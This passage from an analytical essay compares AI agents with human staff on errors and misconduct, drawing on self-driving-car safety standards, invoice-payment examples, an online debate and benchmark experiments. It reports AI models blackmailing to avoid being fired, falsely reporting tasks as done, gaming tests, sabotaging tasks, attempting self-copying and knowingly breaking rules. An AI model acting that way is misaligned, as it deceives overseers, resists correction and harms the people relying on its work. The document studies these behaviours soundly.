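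Britain chose a stricter comparison. The Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart, which advise on law reform, had consulted on whether an automated vehicle should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Parliament chose the first standard in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which calls for safety principles that aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". This is also the legal standard for human driving, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

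In June 2026 the Department for Transport began consulting on how to put the standard into practice. Most of the draft's ten principles cover behavior that an examiner can test, such as obeying traffic laws, anticipating hazards and responding properly to emergency services. Average drivers include skilled people who don't always take care, as well as people who are drunk or distracted, according to the department's *Automated vehicles* (2026). If a developer compares its vehicle with human drivers, the human data must come from comparable places and represent drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

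The department decided against a numerical target, such as having a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers or matching the safest few percent of them. British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, local police records are not always reliable, and crash figures become available only after the government has had to decide whether to authorize the vehicle. The department also rejected a standard higher than "careful and competent", partly because nobody had defined one that examiners could measure.

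Testing how a vehicle behaves avoids the need for mileage data on careful drivers, which is missing. But it assumes that a vehicle that drives like a careful person will crash as rarely as one, which may not be true of a machine that perceives the road differently. The Act requires the government to monitor how the vehicles perform and report every year, which should eventually reveal any mismatch.

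An employer can measure careful people more directly by picking out clerks who follow the payment rules closely and auditing a sample of their work. The sample has to be new, because some clerks who made few errors last quarter will just have been lucky, and using their old figures would set the standard too high.

The median worker works badly as a standard for misconduct, though it may seem like a natural compromise between the average and the best. More than 90% of US financial advisers have no misconduct record, so the median adviser's recorded rate is zero, and no AI with any misconduct could meet that standard.

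Rane (2024), in *Position*, proposes that AI researchers explicitly aim for a standard American courts often use, which judges conduct by what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances. This standard doesn't use rates, and the reasonable person is not the average person, who may sometimes text while driving. The standard also stays the same for people who find it hard to meet. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case from 1837, a man ignored his neighbor's warnings that his haystack was a fire hazard. It caught fire and burned the neighbor's property, and the court rejected the defense that he had not been intelligent enough to foresee this. Rane concludes that a developer can't excuse harm by pointing out that AI models are known to be erratic.

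This test would judge the clerk and the agent one payment at a time. A clerk who pays a crude forgery has been careless even if she makes fewer mistakes than anyone else in the department. The agent would be careless to pay one too, even if it made no more mistakes than human clerks do. Paying a forgery good enough to fool any careful clerk would count against neither of them.

The drawback is that somebody has to judge each case. Rane accepts that reasonableness can't be reduced to a number, and cites a Nevada judge who told a jury that "beyond a reasonable doubt" was about seven and a half on a scale of ten. The state's supreme court reversed him. Reasonableness also varies from place to place. A system built in the US to spot poachers near African wildlife parks might not recognize a farmer protecting his livestock. The reasonable person standard is therefore probably more useful for reviewing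 incidents than for deciding whether to deploy an agent that will make a million payments.

### Better on average and worse in easy cases

Rane also argues that the kind of mistake matters, not just the number, and asks whether a person could understand the mistake, work around it and limit the damage. This is a problem for the second premise, because an AI can do less harm on average and still fail in cases that almost any person would handle.

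Suppose clerks and an AI agent each process the same 10,000 invoices, of which 9,900 are routine and 100 are crude forgeries. The clerks get 50 routine invoices wrong and pay 1 forgery, while the agent gets 10 routine invoices wrong and pays 20 forgeries. With 30 errors to the clerks' 51, the agent passes any test based on average error rates, although it pays 20 times as many forgeries. If one forgery costs as much as a hundred routine errors, the agent also does far more harm. Once criminals learn what the agent misses, they will presumably send more forgeries, and its error rate will soon rise.

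Crash statistics also miss bad driving that doesn't cause a crash. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that they leave out robotaxis that pass school buses, block emergency vehicles or park in bike lanes. Most people avoid the first two. The worst known failure of a kind that people usually avoid did involve a crash. In 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and then dragged her 20 feet. A human driver would very likely have realized that somebody was under the car.

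Breaking the average down by type of case helps but takes a lot of data. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had 19% more crashes with cyclists per mile than human drivers. That figure came from three crashes, and the true rate could have been anywhere from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times it. In Waymo's later, larger dataset, its cars had 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected from the benchmark. British regulators would have been right to worry about the first figure, since under one of the draft principles automated vehicles should not put any group of road users at disproportionately greater risk.

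### What the employer would otherwise do

The forged invoices also show a flaw in the first premise, since the employer doesn't have to choose between the clerks and the agent. She could give the routine invoices to the agent and send anything unusual, such as a supplier's new bank details, to a clerk. If that rule caught all the forgeries, the total would be 11 errors, compared with the 51 or 30 that either would make alone.

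She could also keep the clerks and give them software that flags suspicious invoices, or keep the agent and have a person approve its larger payments. If clerks with such software made 2 unauthorized payments in 10,000, an agent that made 4 would be better than the clerks were without the software but worse than the clerks with it. The argument works only if the agent is compared with the best arrangement she could realistically adopt.

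For cars, the argument still holds when the comparison is with a person who has automated help. By Waymo's account, automatic emergency braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead. These are about a quarter of all crashes, so the system prevents roughly one crash in eight, a much smaller reduction than Waymo's driverless cars achieve. In office work, a person assisted by AI may well do better than AI alone.

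But combining people and machines doesn't always help. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that drivers who supervise partly automated cars lose attention because the task is monotonous, and that many trust the system too much. A manager who approves hundreds of correct payments a day may do the same. The employer therefore has to measure how well the person and the AI perform together.

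An AI's measured performance may already reflect human help. Waymo's cars can request advice from remote staff in unusual situations, which the company says has helped it expand safely. Its crash rate therefore measures the cars and staff together. Similarly, an employer who tests an agent while a manager approves its large payments, then drops the approvals to save money, has not tested the arrangement she now uses.

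The AI may also do work that nobody would otherwise have done. A robotaxi trip prevents harm on average if it replaces a trip with a human driver, but not if the passenger would have stayed at home or taken the train. Teoh and colleagues counted 64 Waymo crashes, 31 of which involved cars with nobody inside, and noted that extra traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit to the public. Similarly, if an agent writes reports that no employer would have paid a person to write, it adds errors without replacing any, regardless of how much the total amount of work grows.

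### A baseline that moves

The third premise, that nothing else important changes, can fail in many ways. Responsibility for errors may change, though courts may prevent this. Rane describes a Canadian tribunal that held an airline liable for false information its chatbot had given to customers. The human baseline also changes because the remaining staff will be using AI too, which employers may overlook.

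Clerks' error rate could rise or fall once they use AI themselves. If they use it to check their work, they may go from 5 unauthorized payments in 10,000 to 2 within a year, and an agent that makes 4 would no longer pass. If they start to approve whatever the software suggests, their rate may rise to 8, and the employer would then accept an agent that makes 7, which it would have rejected a year earlier.

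The human rate can also change even when people work as carefully as before. Suppose that nine in ten invoices are easy, and that clerks make 2 unauthorized payments per 10,000 easy invoices and 32 per 10,000 hard ones. Their average is 5 per 10,000 (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 32). If the agent takes over the easy invoices, the clerks' average rises to 32, because they now handle only hard ones. Even if the agent makes 4 unauthorized payments per 10,000 easy invoices, twice the clerks' rate on the same work, an employer who compares 4 with 32 will conclude that the agent is far better than her staff.

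Measuring the clerks before the agent arrives avoids this, but the baseline goes out of date. The British government aims to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured on the roads by 65% between 2022–24 and 2035. If it succeeds and traffic stays constant, an automated car that only matches the drivers of 2024 will be almost three times as dangerous as the traffic around it in 2035. The 2024 Act partly deals with this through a second aim, that roads should be safer with automated vehicles than they would be without them. An employer could do something similar by having a few clerks process a random sample of all invoices each year, using whatever tools are then standard.

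### Why an improvement may not be good enough

Even if all three premises hold, the argument supports only choosing the agent over the clerks, not leaving the agent as it is. In the earlier example, a known fix would reduce the agent's unauthorized payments from 4 in 10,000 to 1. The same argument applies to this fix. Either the fixed or the unfixed agent will pay the invoices, the fixed one does less harm, and, if the fix is cheap, nothing else important changes. So anyone who accepted the argument for replacing the clerks should also accept it for fixing the agent.

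This is a reason to keep requiring improvement once an AI matches the human rate. Waymo similarly treats the comparison with human drivers as evidence of its cars' benefit, and uses a separate safety review to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. The British draft also calls the careful and competent driver a minimum standard.

The employer may still have good reason to skip the fix if it is expensive. At a million payments a year, the fix would prevent 300 unauthorized payments, and she has to decide whether that is worth the money. The 500 that the clerks used to make are irrelevant to that decision, because the clerks are no longer the alternative.

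## The argument that employers already tolerate some misconduct

An employer who skips an expensive fix for her AI agent's misbehavior can defend the decision by pointing to how she treats her staff. She knows some of them pad their expenses, lie about unfinished work or steal, and she employs people anyway. She could catch more of them by auditing every payment, but she doesn't think it's worth the money. If she tolerates a certain rate of misconduct from her staff, it seems inconsistent to demand a lower rate from an agent.

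The case for replacing the clerks depended on what would happen without the agent. This argument depends only on consistency, so it would apply even if the agent replaced nobody:

1. Employers knowingly accept some rate of misconduct among their staff.
2. We should treat like cases alike.
3. An agent with the same rate of the same misconduct is a like case.
4. So employers may accept that rate from the agent too.

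The first premise is hard to deny. McKenzie, in *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*, argues that the best level of fraud is greater than zero, while admitting that this sounds like an attempt to be clever. The reason is that prevention costs money. Say an auditor costs $80,000 a year. The first one an employer hires prevents $300,000 of theft, the second prevents another $100,000, and a third would prevent another $30,000. She should hire two and live with the thefts that the third would have stopped. If x is her spending on prevention and L(x) is the loss that remains, she wants the lowest total of

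x + L(x),

and she reaches it at the point where one more dollar of prevention saves only one more dollar of losses.

Some employers even keep people they have caught. In ACFE's fraud cases, 4% of the fraudsters received no punishment and 6% received only a warning, although each examiner was describing the largest fraud they had investigated. About 14% of the fraudsters had been disciplined for fraud before, and in 65% of those cases at least some of the discipline came from the organization they defrauded. So roughly one fraudster in eleven had already been disciplined for fraud by the same employer.

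Most of the disagreement is about the third premise.

### Kokotajlo and Shah on ordinary employees

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, argued online with Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, about how AI models compare with ordinary staff.

Kokotajlo imagines a growing nonprofit that hires ten thousand copies of one person, who thinks 50 times faster than everyone else. The founders hope to retire one day and leave such hires in charge, so they need to know how far they can trust them. He then describes Anthropic's Claude models as a family of these hires. They flatter their managers, and in tests that recruiters set up to tempt them, they often do the wrong thing, such as blackmailing a colleague to avoid being fired. Roughly 98% of the time they do their jobs well, as far as anyone can tell. In the other 2% they seem to mislead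 their managers knowingly, for example by reporting unfinished tasks as finished or vouching for code that another copy immediately calls terrible.

AIs also cheat on assignments. For example, an AI assigned to write code for a hard problem finds the tests that its manager plans to run and writes code that passes them without solving the problem. Kokotajlo thinks AIs do this far more often than human employees do, and that an employer would have fired a person who behaved this way.

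The 2% figure is an impression, and Kokotajlo doesn't say how many tasks it covers or who judged them. The rate probably varies enormously with the type of work. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research reports in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that he saw Claude Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time on some very hard tasks without clean automatic grading. He expects much less trouble on typical programming tasks where the user works closely with the model.

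Shah replied that Kokotajlo was drastically overestimating ordinary employees, and went through the list:

- People fail temptation tests too. Shah mentions the Milgram experiment, in which volunteers obeyed orders to give what they believed were painful electric shocks, though he isn't sure what to conclude from it.
- Job candidates prepare for interviews, so employers already have to allow for people who behave better when they know they are being tested.
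- Employees mislead their managers, and many brag about it to each other. They are just better than AI models at not getting caught.
- Flattery is very common among senior staff. Shah thinks it is rarer among junior staff only because others would notice and object.
- AI models probably do cheat on assignments more often than people, but that is because people take care not to get caught. Where corruption is widespread and goes unpunished, he might expect people to cheat more.

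Kokotajlo accepted that people have these problems, though he thought Claude had them worse. He added that things are not fine with people either, since nonprofits often drift from their original mission as they grow, and said that hires who think 50 times faster would make this much worse. Shah agreed that organizations drift but doubted that this was a massive risk, or that a 50-fold speed advantage would matter much more than having 100 times as many employees, as some companies and governments do.

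Shah then asked what it means to say that an employer would have fired Claude. Firing an AI is legally easy, yet people keep paying for Claude despite the behavior Kokotajlo describes. He agreed that almost nobody would use Claude if it performed as it does now but were as slow and expensive as a person.

This last concession weakens the tolerance argument. If customers put up with Claude's conduct because Claude is fast and cheap, their tolerance does not show that its conduct meets the standard they apply to staff.

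Whether an employee "would have been fired" depends on what managers notice, and much human misconduct stays hidden. If an employee reports on 1,000 tasks a year and knowingly misstates 2% of them, a manager who spots one in 20 of the false reports will see one a year and may well let it pass. A manager who spots all 20 will probably fire the employee. So Kokotajlo can be right that no employer would keep a person known to behave like Claude, even if Shah is also right that employers keep many people who behave that way. Neither has a figure for how often employees mislead their managers, so they can't settle whether 2% is high.

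They weren't trying to set a tolerable rate, either. Shah said that if these were the only problems with using AI for safety research, he would be optimistic enough to work on something else. But he thought good behavior from today's models is little evidence of whether more capable ones will scheme against their developers.

### Sanctions and liability

Employers tolerate misconduct in that they keep hiring people, but they seldom tolerate it from those they catch. In ACFE's cases, employers fired 68% of the fraudsters, suspended 9% or put them on probation, and allowed or required 8% to resign. They sued in 25% of cases. The threat of these penalties presumably keeps many other employees honest, and a clerk who steals may have to repay the money, but an AI agent has no job or savings to lose.

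*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes an "accountability wedge" between the party that people hold responsible and the party that can face consequences. One manager told the researchers that when the AI makes a mistake, the fault lies with the technology, but nobody is going to give it a bad performance review or withhold its bonus. Matthew Kropp of Boston Consulting Group, one of the researchers, says in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) that nobody can hire or fire an AI, so some person has to be responsible for the process.

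A defender of the tolerance argument can reply that the human rate already includes the effect of sanctions. If clerks make 5 unauthorized payments in 10,000 under threat of dismissal, and an agent makes 5 under no threat, the company loses the same amount. Sanctions also work less well than one might hope. Employers fired 75% of ordinary employees who committed fraud but only 52% of owners and executives who did, although the median fraud by owners and executives was more than nine times as large. Employers did not punish 12% of the owners and executives at all, compared with 2% of the employees.

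Dismissal may move the problem elsewhere. Mason Wilder, ACFE's research director, says in Security Management's *New Report Highlights Limitations of Relying on Background Screening as Fraud Prevention* (2026) that many fraudsters don't see losing a job as a serious consequence, because they can find another employer with the same weakness. Employers referred 69% of cases to law enforcement in 2008 and 54% in the report's latest edition. About half of those that made no referral thought internal discipline was enough.

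Employers can also control an agent in ways they can't control a clerk. They can run it on the same invoice a thousand times before it handles real money, read its logs, and change its instructions overnight. Shah had this in mind when he wrote that we have imperfect solutions for dishonest people and could have much better ones for AI.

Fear of punishment also has a drawback, because it gives people a reason to hide what they did. Greenblatt found that Claude often stopped early and reported success, but usually admitted that it hadn't followed all the instructions as soon as he asked. Few employees who had faked a report would admit it so readily. Asking an agent directly could therefore be an easy check, though not a sufficient one. Greenblatt also had to ask other copies of the model to review the work, and the write-ups sometimes convinced them that all was well.

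This reply deals with the average loss, but sanctions also give a clerk who fears dismissal a reason to behave in situations that nobody foresaw, whereas an agent's tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to include. And when a clerk steals, the employer can try to recover the money from him. When an agent causes the loss, she bears it herself unless her contract lets her recover it from the vendor. So the objection shows that somebody has to answer for what the agent does, but not that an agent needs a lower rate than a clerk. Wiles and colleagues suggest pairing each agent with a person who is ultimately responsible for its work.

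### Expecting theft and permitting it

A shop that budgets for shoplifting still stops the shoplifters it sees. IRMI, which publishes guidance on risk and insurance, says finance departments face a paradox: no amount of fraud is acceptable, yet no company can stop all of it. On this view, the human rate is a forecast of how much misconduct will occur. A clerk who has made an unauthorized payment can't defend herself by saying that the department expected five this year and has had only four, but the tolerance argument would give an AI agent that defense.

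The reply is that an employer's spending shows what she tolerates, regardless of her code of conduct. If she could prevent the last few thefts and decides not to, she has accepted them. This seems right, but she has accepted only the loss that remains after she takes every precaution worth its cost, and the size of that loss depends on what precautions cost.

Preventing further misconduct may cost much less for an agent. Suppose the employer with two auditors could add a $5,000 monitor that would prevent $40,000 of unauthorized payments by the agent. She ought to buy it even if the agent already does no worse than the clerks, for the same reason she hired the second auditor. But if the agent's remaining violations are trivial and very expensive to prevent, she could reasonably accept more of them than the clerks commit. To be consistent, she must weigh the cost of prevention against the harm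 prevented for both the agent and the clerks, and she will usually end up accepting different rates of misconduct from each.

It also requires the employer to respond to individual cases in the same way. If she investigates every unauthorized payment by a clerk, even if they are rare, she should investigate every one by the agent.

### What a lie reveals about character

Employers often fire people for small lies. A forged $20 taxi receipt costs the company almost nothing, but a manager who finds one will wonder what else the employee has forged. This suspicion is reasonable when the employee is human. Financial advisers with a misconduct record, for instance, are about five times as likely to offend as the average adviser.

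Greenblatt wrote in April 2026 that he would consider a human colleague "pathologically dishonest" if they acted as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had in his work. He had used the models for months, mostly on large tasks that were hard to check, and they oversold their results and played down problems. One ran a script to set up new machines, saw errors showing that the script had failed, and reported that the task was done. Another had to merge several solutions to a problem and summarize how they differed. It did not clearly point out that one solution got its high score by cheating, although it said so immediately when he asked.

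He adds that traits that go together in people need not go together in AI models, so the analogy has limits. He saw no direct lie that was obviously intentional, but a model that could stop only by stating that it had completed a checklist sometimes did so falsely. He doesn't think the models were pursuing a hidden goal or sabotaging his work. He guesses that training rewarded work that looked finished, mainly on hard-to-grade tasks, and that the models learned to look successful.

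If that is right, a model that oversells its code may have no tendency to steal from the accounts, and an employer who treated it like a lying clerk would be too harsh. An employer could also be too trusting. A clerk with ten years of honest bookkeeping is unlikely to start copying colleagues' passwords, but an agent with a perfect record on invoices might do so the first time its own password fails, because the two behaviors may be unrelated.

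A third participant in the exchange between Kokotajlo and Shah thought the comparison was unfair to Claude. This participant argued that employees spend much of their effort on their own goals, such as a promotion or next year's budget, and that managers take this for granted. Claude, by contrast, seems to think almost entirely about the task, and people can read its written reasoning, though imperfectly. Kokotajlo agreed that models trained on short tasks are less likely to have goals of their own, and that developers have somewhat better access to a model's thoughts than to a person's. He considered this real but limited good news.

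The objection weakens the third premise most, since it means that a clerk and an agent with identical misconduct rates may differ greatly in what they will do next. The best reply is probably to test an agent separately for overselling, theft and misuse of passwords instead of inferring how it would behave. Greenblatt's experience suggests caution about existing tests. He found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 much less well behaved than Anthropic's safety reports had led him to expect, and attributes this partly to his unusual tasks and partly to the company tuning its models to its own measurements. He put the chance that these particular problems would be greatly reduced within a year at about 70%, and the chance that they would virtually disappear at about 45%.

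### AI as an insider risk

In some jobs, "treat like cases alike" leads to more control of AI, not more tolerance. Pistillo and colleagues, from the AI safety organization Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, apply the principle to AI models in US government agencies and their contractors. The government defines insider risk as the danger that somebody with authorized access will use it, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. The definition doesn't depend on motive, so it can cover an AI model without anyone deciding whether the model has a character or intentions.

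The US military already runs AI models on its classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has reached more than 1.3 million users. In research settings, models have leaked information, attempted blackmail, sabotaged tasks and tried to copy themselves. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that these tests don't show that models will do the same in real use. But models also make ordinary mistakes, and a mistake with a classified document can be a security breach.

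The government judges applicants for comparable access against a common set of guidelines, vets them continuously once they are approved, and monitors what they do on classified networks. Most of the rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover an AI model. Pistillo and colleagues infer that a model could pose a higher risk than an official because no comparable program exists for models. They recommend, at a minimum, adversarial tests in conditions that match the actual job, continuous monitoring that blocks harmful actions, and further controls that would prevent harm even if a model got past both. They also want agencies to decide in advance which behaviors disqualify a model and how to withdraw its access.

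Pistillo and colleagues overstate the similarity when they call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people, because background checks rely on a person's past and a newly released model hardly has one. They partly allow for this by asking agencies to keep checking a model's reliability rather than treat approval at purchase as final.

In these jobs, a tolerable rate of misconduct also means little, because one incident can do enormous damage. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, passed counterintelligence secrets to a foreign power and went undetected for decades. Every intelligence agency knows that it may employ someone like him, but none would consider one such spy per generation acceptable.

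### Evidence of a double standard

People who make the tolerance argument often complain that humans forgive each other for things they would never forgive in a machine. There is some evidence for this, but less than one would expect from the most quoted numbers.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, surveyed 4,566 Americans in three studies. In the first, they asked how much safer than the average driver a ride-sharing car would have to be before people would accept a ride. Half the respondents answered for a self-driving car and half for a human driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average, and even fewer would accept a human driver at that level, so prejudice against machines does not seem to explain the reluctance. The main reason seems to be that people overrate their own driving. The median respondent believed that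 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as he or she did.

The third study gives better evidence of a double standard. Shariff and colleagues told half the participants that most people overrate their own driving, then asked everyone how safe a driver they would require. On average, people wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of American drivers, and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%. The participants who had heard about overrating rated their own driving 12 percentile points lower than the others did and demanded less of human drivers, but they demanded about as much of self-driving cars as the others did. All the choices were hypothetical, and people may behave differently when the choice is real.

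A small poll in a Danish hospital found a similar gap. The radiology department had begun using an AI system to read knee X-rays for arthritis, and it got the first patient wrong. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, asked staff what error rates they would accept from people and from AI on this task. The 44 answers analyzed averaged 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI. In earlier research, human readers had disagreed with experts in 10 to 14% of such cases, and this AI system in 13%. The staff's limit for people was therefore close to the rate people achieve, while their limit for AI was lower than either had achieved.

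*Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, found that 30.3% said a diagnostic AI system must have an error rate as low as the best-performing dermatologist's.

Studies of blame are less consistent. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* cites experiments in which people judged AI systems less harshly than humans for breaking the same moral norms, and others in which people blamed AI systems as much or more. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), either a person told an AI to make money or an AI told a person to, and the one given the goal decided independently to hack bank accounts. In both cases, participants put more of the blame on the one who did the hacking. Blaming an AI system less also doesn't always mean tolerating more mistakes from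 it. Someone may think that an AI system can't be guilty of anything and, for that reason, want it to make fewer mistakes.

### When the AI has a name and a manager

Some evidence suggests that people in offices check an agent's work less when it is treated as an employee. *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, reports on a BCG study of more than 1,200 managers, who found 18% fewer errors in documents when they believed an AI employee had written them. The working paper by Wiles and colleagues describes the same experiment in detail and reports a narrower result.

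Researchers surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 813 of whom gave usable answers in the experiment. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Everyone in a given field received the same documents, but the researchers told a third of the managers that an AI tool had drafted them, a third that an AI employee named ALEX-3 had, and a third that a human employee named Alex had. Across all 813, the label made no significant difference to any of the main results.

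The effect appeared only among the 23% of surveyed managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organizational charts. The researchers scored reviews from 0 to 1, counting both missed errors and false alarms. In this group, the average score was 0.44 for the "AI tool" label and about 0.07 lower for the "AI employee" label, a drop of 16%. Managers in the "AI employee" group also took less responsibility for the documents, assigning themselves about 42% of it, compared with 51% in the "AI tool" group. The share who asked for an additional review rose from about 50% to 72%, even though an unnecessary request would cost them money. The "human employee" label produced no comparable drop in accuracy.

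If the same 23% applies to the people in the experiment, the results for each label in this group come from only about 60 managers, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The pattern is still plausible. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that one manager told the researchers that people ask why "Kevin" made a mistake when the company's agent gets something wrong.

This matters for the payments example because a manager's signature is often the main safeguard. Wiles and colleagues describe an imaginary AI employee called Heath Ledger that matches invoices to purchase orders and prepares payments, which a manager must approve. If an employer treats Heath as just another clerk, the manager may check its work less carefully than she would a human clerk's. More bad payments would then go out, even if Heath made no more mistakes than before.

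### Bias or good reason

Some of the strictness toward machines looks like bias. Shariff and colleagues cite an experiment in which people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. Unless that harm was about a hundred times worse than going unprotected, they accepted a greater danger to avoid being hurt by something meant to protect them. People who reject a safer self-driving car for the same reason are making the same mistake.

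Other reasons are stronger. The Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from an AI system. Most felt that to err is human and that technology should simply work, which is a weak argument. But two of them pointed out that one radiologist can miss only a few cancers in a day, whereas an AI system's errors are systematic. That is a reason, unrelated to prejudice, to worry about a fault present in every copy of a model.

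Patients also say that AI systems, unlike doctors, can't learn from their mistakes, according to the review *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*. This is true of many medical systems. Lenskjold and colleagues note that US regulators usually approve such systems in a "locked" form, so they give the same answer to the same X-ray on day 100 as on day one. The claim is less true of an office agent, because its employer can change its instructions after each incident, though this doesn't happen automatically.

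The objections about sanctions and character mostly justify conditions, such as a responsible person and wider testing, and do not by themselves justify a lower misconduct rate. An employer who has met those conditions needs a further reason, such as an easy fix or the risk of a shared fault, to require that the agent make half as many unauthorized payments as a clerk. There is slight evidence that the public might accept this. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* asked people with an eye disease to rank different ways of deciding on their treatment. They cared most about the error rate and about having a second reader check the result. They cared little whether a human or an AI made the decision, and hardly minded which of the two checked it.

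## Experiments that put people and AI agents through the same tasks

An employer who wants to know whether her AI agent behaves worse than her clerks could give both the same invoices and count the unauthorized payments. Researchers have rarely made this kind of comparison for misbehavior, and most studies test agents alone. Two experiments from 2026 did compare people with agents, one on copyright and one on copying websites. Noam Kolt of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem is an author of both.

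### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose the employer hides ten invoices above the approval limit in a batch of 500 and gives the batch to the agent and a group of clerks. The comparison can still be flawed even though both have the same task.

Clerks usually learn a rule from a manual, while a developer may write it into the agent's instructions, and this can greatly affect how often the agent breaks it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule. When the user stated the rule, the models broke it in 4.7% of runs. When it appeared only in an internal document, they broke it in 32.2%. When software kept sending the agents back to work, the rates rose to 8.5% and 43.6%, and in almost all violations of the documented rule the agent had opened the relevant passage first. So an employer who puts the rule in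 the agent's instructions but leaves clerks to find it in a manual will probably make the agent look better than it is.

People and agents also need to face the same temptation to break the rules. In Lee and colleagues' simulated offices, every approver was away and the agents couldn't message anyone, so an agent that followed the approval rule had to leave the job unfinished. A clerk who can walk over to her manager's desk is much less tempted to break the rule.

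The employer should score what both groups do, not what they say they would do. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, asked seven models about dilemmas at work, such as whether to mark a failing software test as skipped. Answering as themselves, the models chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. But when the researchers gave it programming tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so no honest solution could pass every test, it cheated in 86% of them. People's answers may be just as unreliable, so an anonymous survey of clerks shouldn't be compared with an agent's logs.

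Automatic scoring helps hold people and AI agents to the same standard. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), AI agents run rival vending businesses and email each other, and a program checks most of their factual claims against the simulator's records. The same program could check emails written by people.

Finally, the human participants should resemble the staff in question, or readers should at least be able to see how they differ. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers who use a human baseline to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them and how their test differed from the AI's.

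### Choosing pictures for a hiking website

In *Copyright-Bench*, Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) asked 11 AI models and 176 people to choose a picture for a hiking website, for T-shirts and caps, or for the cover of an investor presentation. Half of the 200 available photographs came from the US National Park Service and were free for anyone to use. The other half came from a commercial picture library, and using one without a license would infringe copyright. The researchers matched the free and protected photographs to look equally good. To tell them apart, a person or an agent had to open a picture's details and read the copyright notice.

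The human participants came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people for paid studies, and earned $12 an hour. They saw the same pictures and nearly the same instructions as the models. Hui and colleagues told the participants the study was about design preferences, so they wouldn't think about copyright unless the instructions mentioned it.

The instructions came in four versions. This table shows the share of tasks in which people and three of the models chose a protected picture, averaged over the three kinds of task.

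| Instruction | People | Claude 4.5 Opus | GPT-5.2 | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 36.3% | 38.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| Hurry | 35.8% | 40.4% | 42.9% | 54.2% |
| Respect copyright | 2.2% | 10.8% | 13.3% | 24.6% |
| Hurry, and don't worry about copyright | 47.6% | 20.7% | 25.8% | 65.7% |
| Average of all four | 30.5% | 27.6% | 30.6% | 48.6% |

With neutral instructions, people and the two leading models were about equally bad at avoiding copyright-protected pictures. When reminded to respect copyright, people did better than every model. They chose protected pictures between 0% and 6.6% of the time, depending on the task, compared with roughly 10 to 18% for the seven proprietary models. But when told not to worry about copyright, people chose protected pictures in 46 to 50% of tasks, more often than any proprietary model did.

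Whether Claude 4.5 Opus passes the test "at or below the human rate" depends on one sentence in the instructions. Averaging doesn't solve this, because people and GPT-5.2 have almost the same overall average even though they respond to the instructions very differently. An employer should therefore compare people and AI agents under the instruction she will actually use. If reminding everybody about copyright has no drawbacks, she should compare them with that reminder included.

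Surprisingly, all seven proprietary models violated copyright less often with the last instruction than with neutral instructions. Hui and colleagues suggest that any mention of copyright, even to dismiss it, may prompt these models to comply. The four open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, violated copyright more often, as one might expect.

It helps to know what carelessness alone would produce. Since half the pictures are protected, somebody who never reads a copyright notice will choose a protected one half the time. If a share *s* of participants read the notices and use only free pictures, and the rest choose blindly, then

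violation rate = (1 − s) ÷ 2.

By this formula, people behaved as if 27% of them checked when the instructions were neutral, 96% when reminded, and 5% when told not to worry. For Claude 4.5 Opus, the figures were 23%, 78% and 59%. The formula is a simplification, because some agents read the notice and used the picture anyway. But it suggests that people who were told not to worry mostly stopped checking, and didn't seek out protected pictures.

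An analysis of 100 violations by three models partly supports this reading. In about 45% of them, the agent never opened the copyright information, which makes the violation look more like error than misconduct. In about 25%, it read the notice but lost track of it, or assumed that the user already had the rights because the picture was in the project folder. In about 10%, the cases closest to misconduct, it acknowledged the legal risk but put the user's wishes first.

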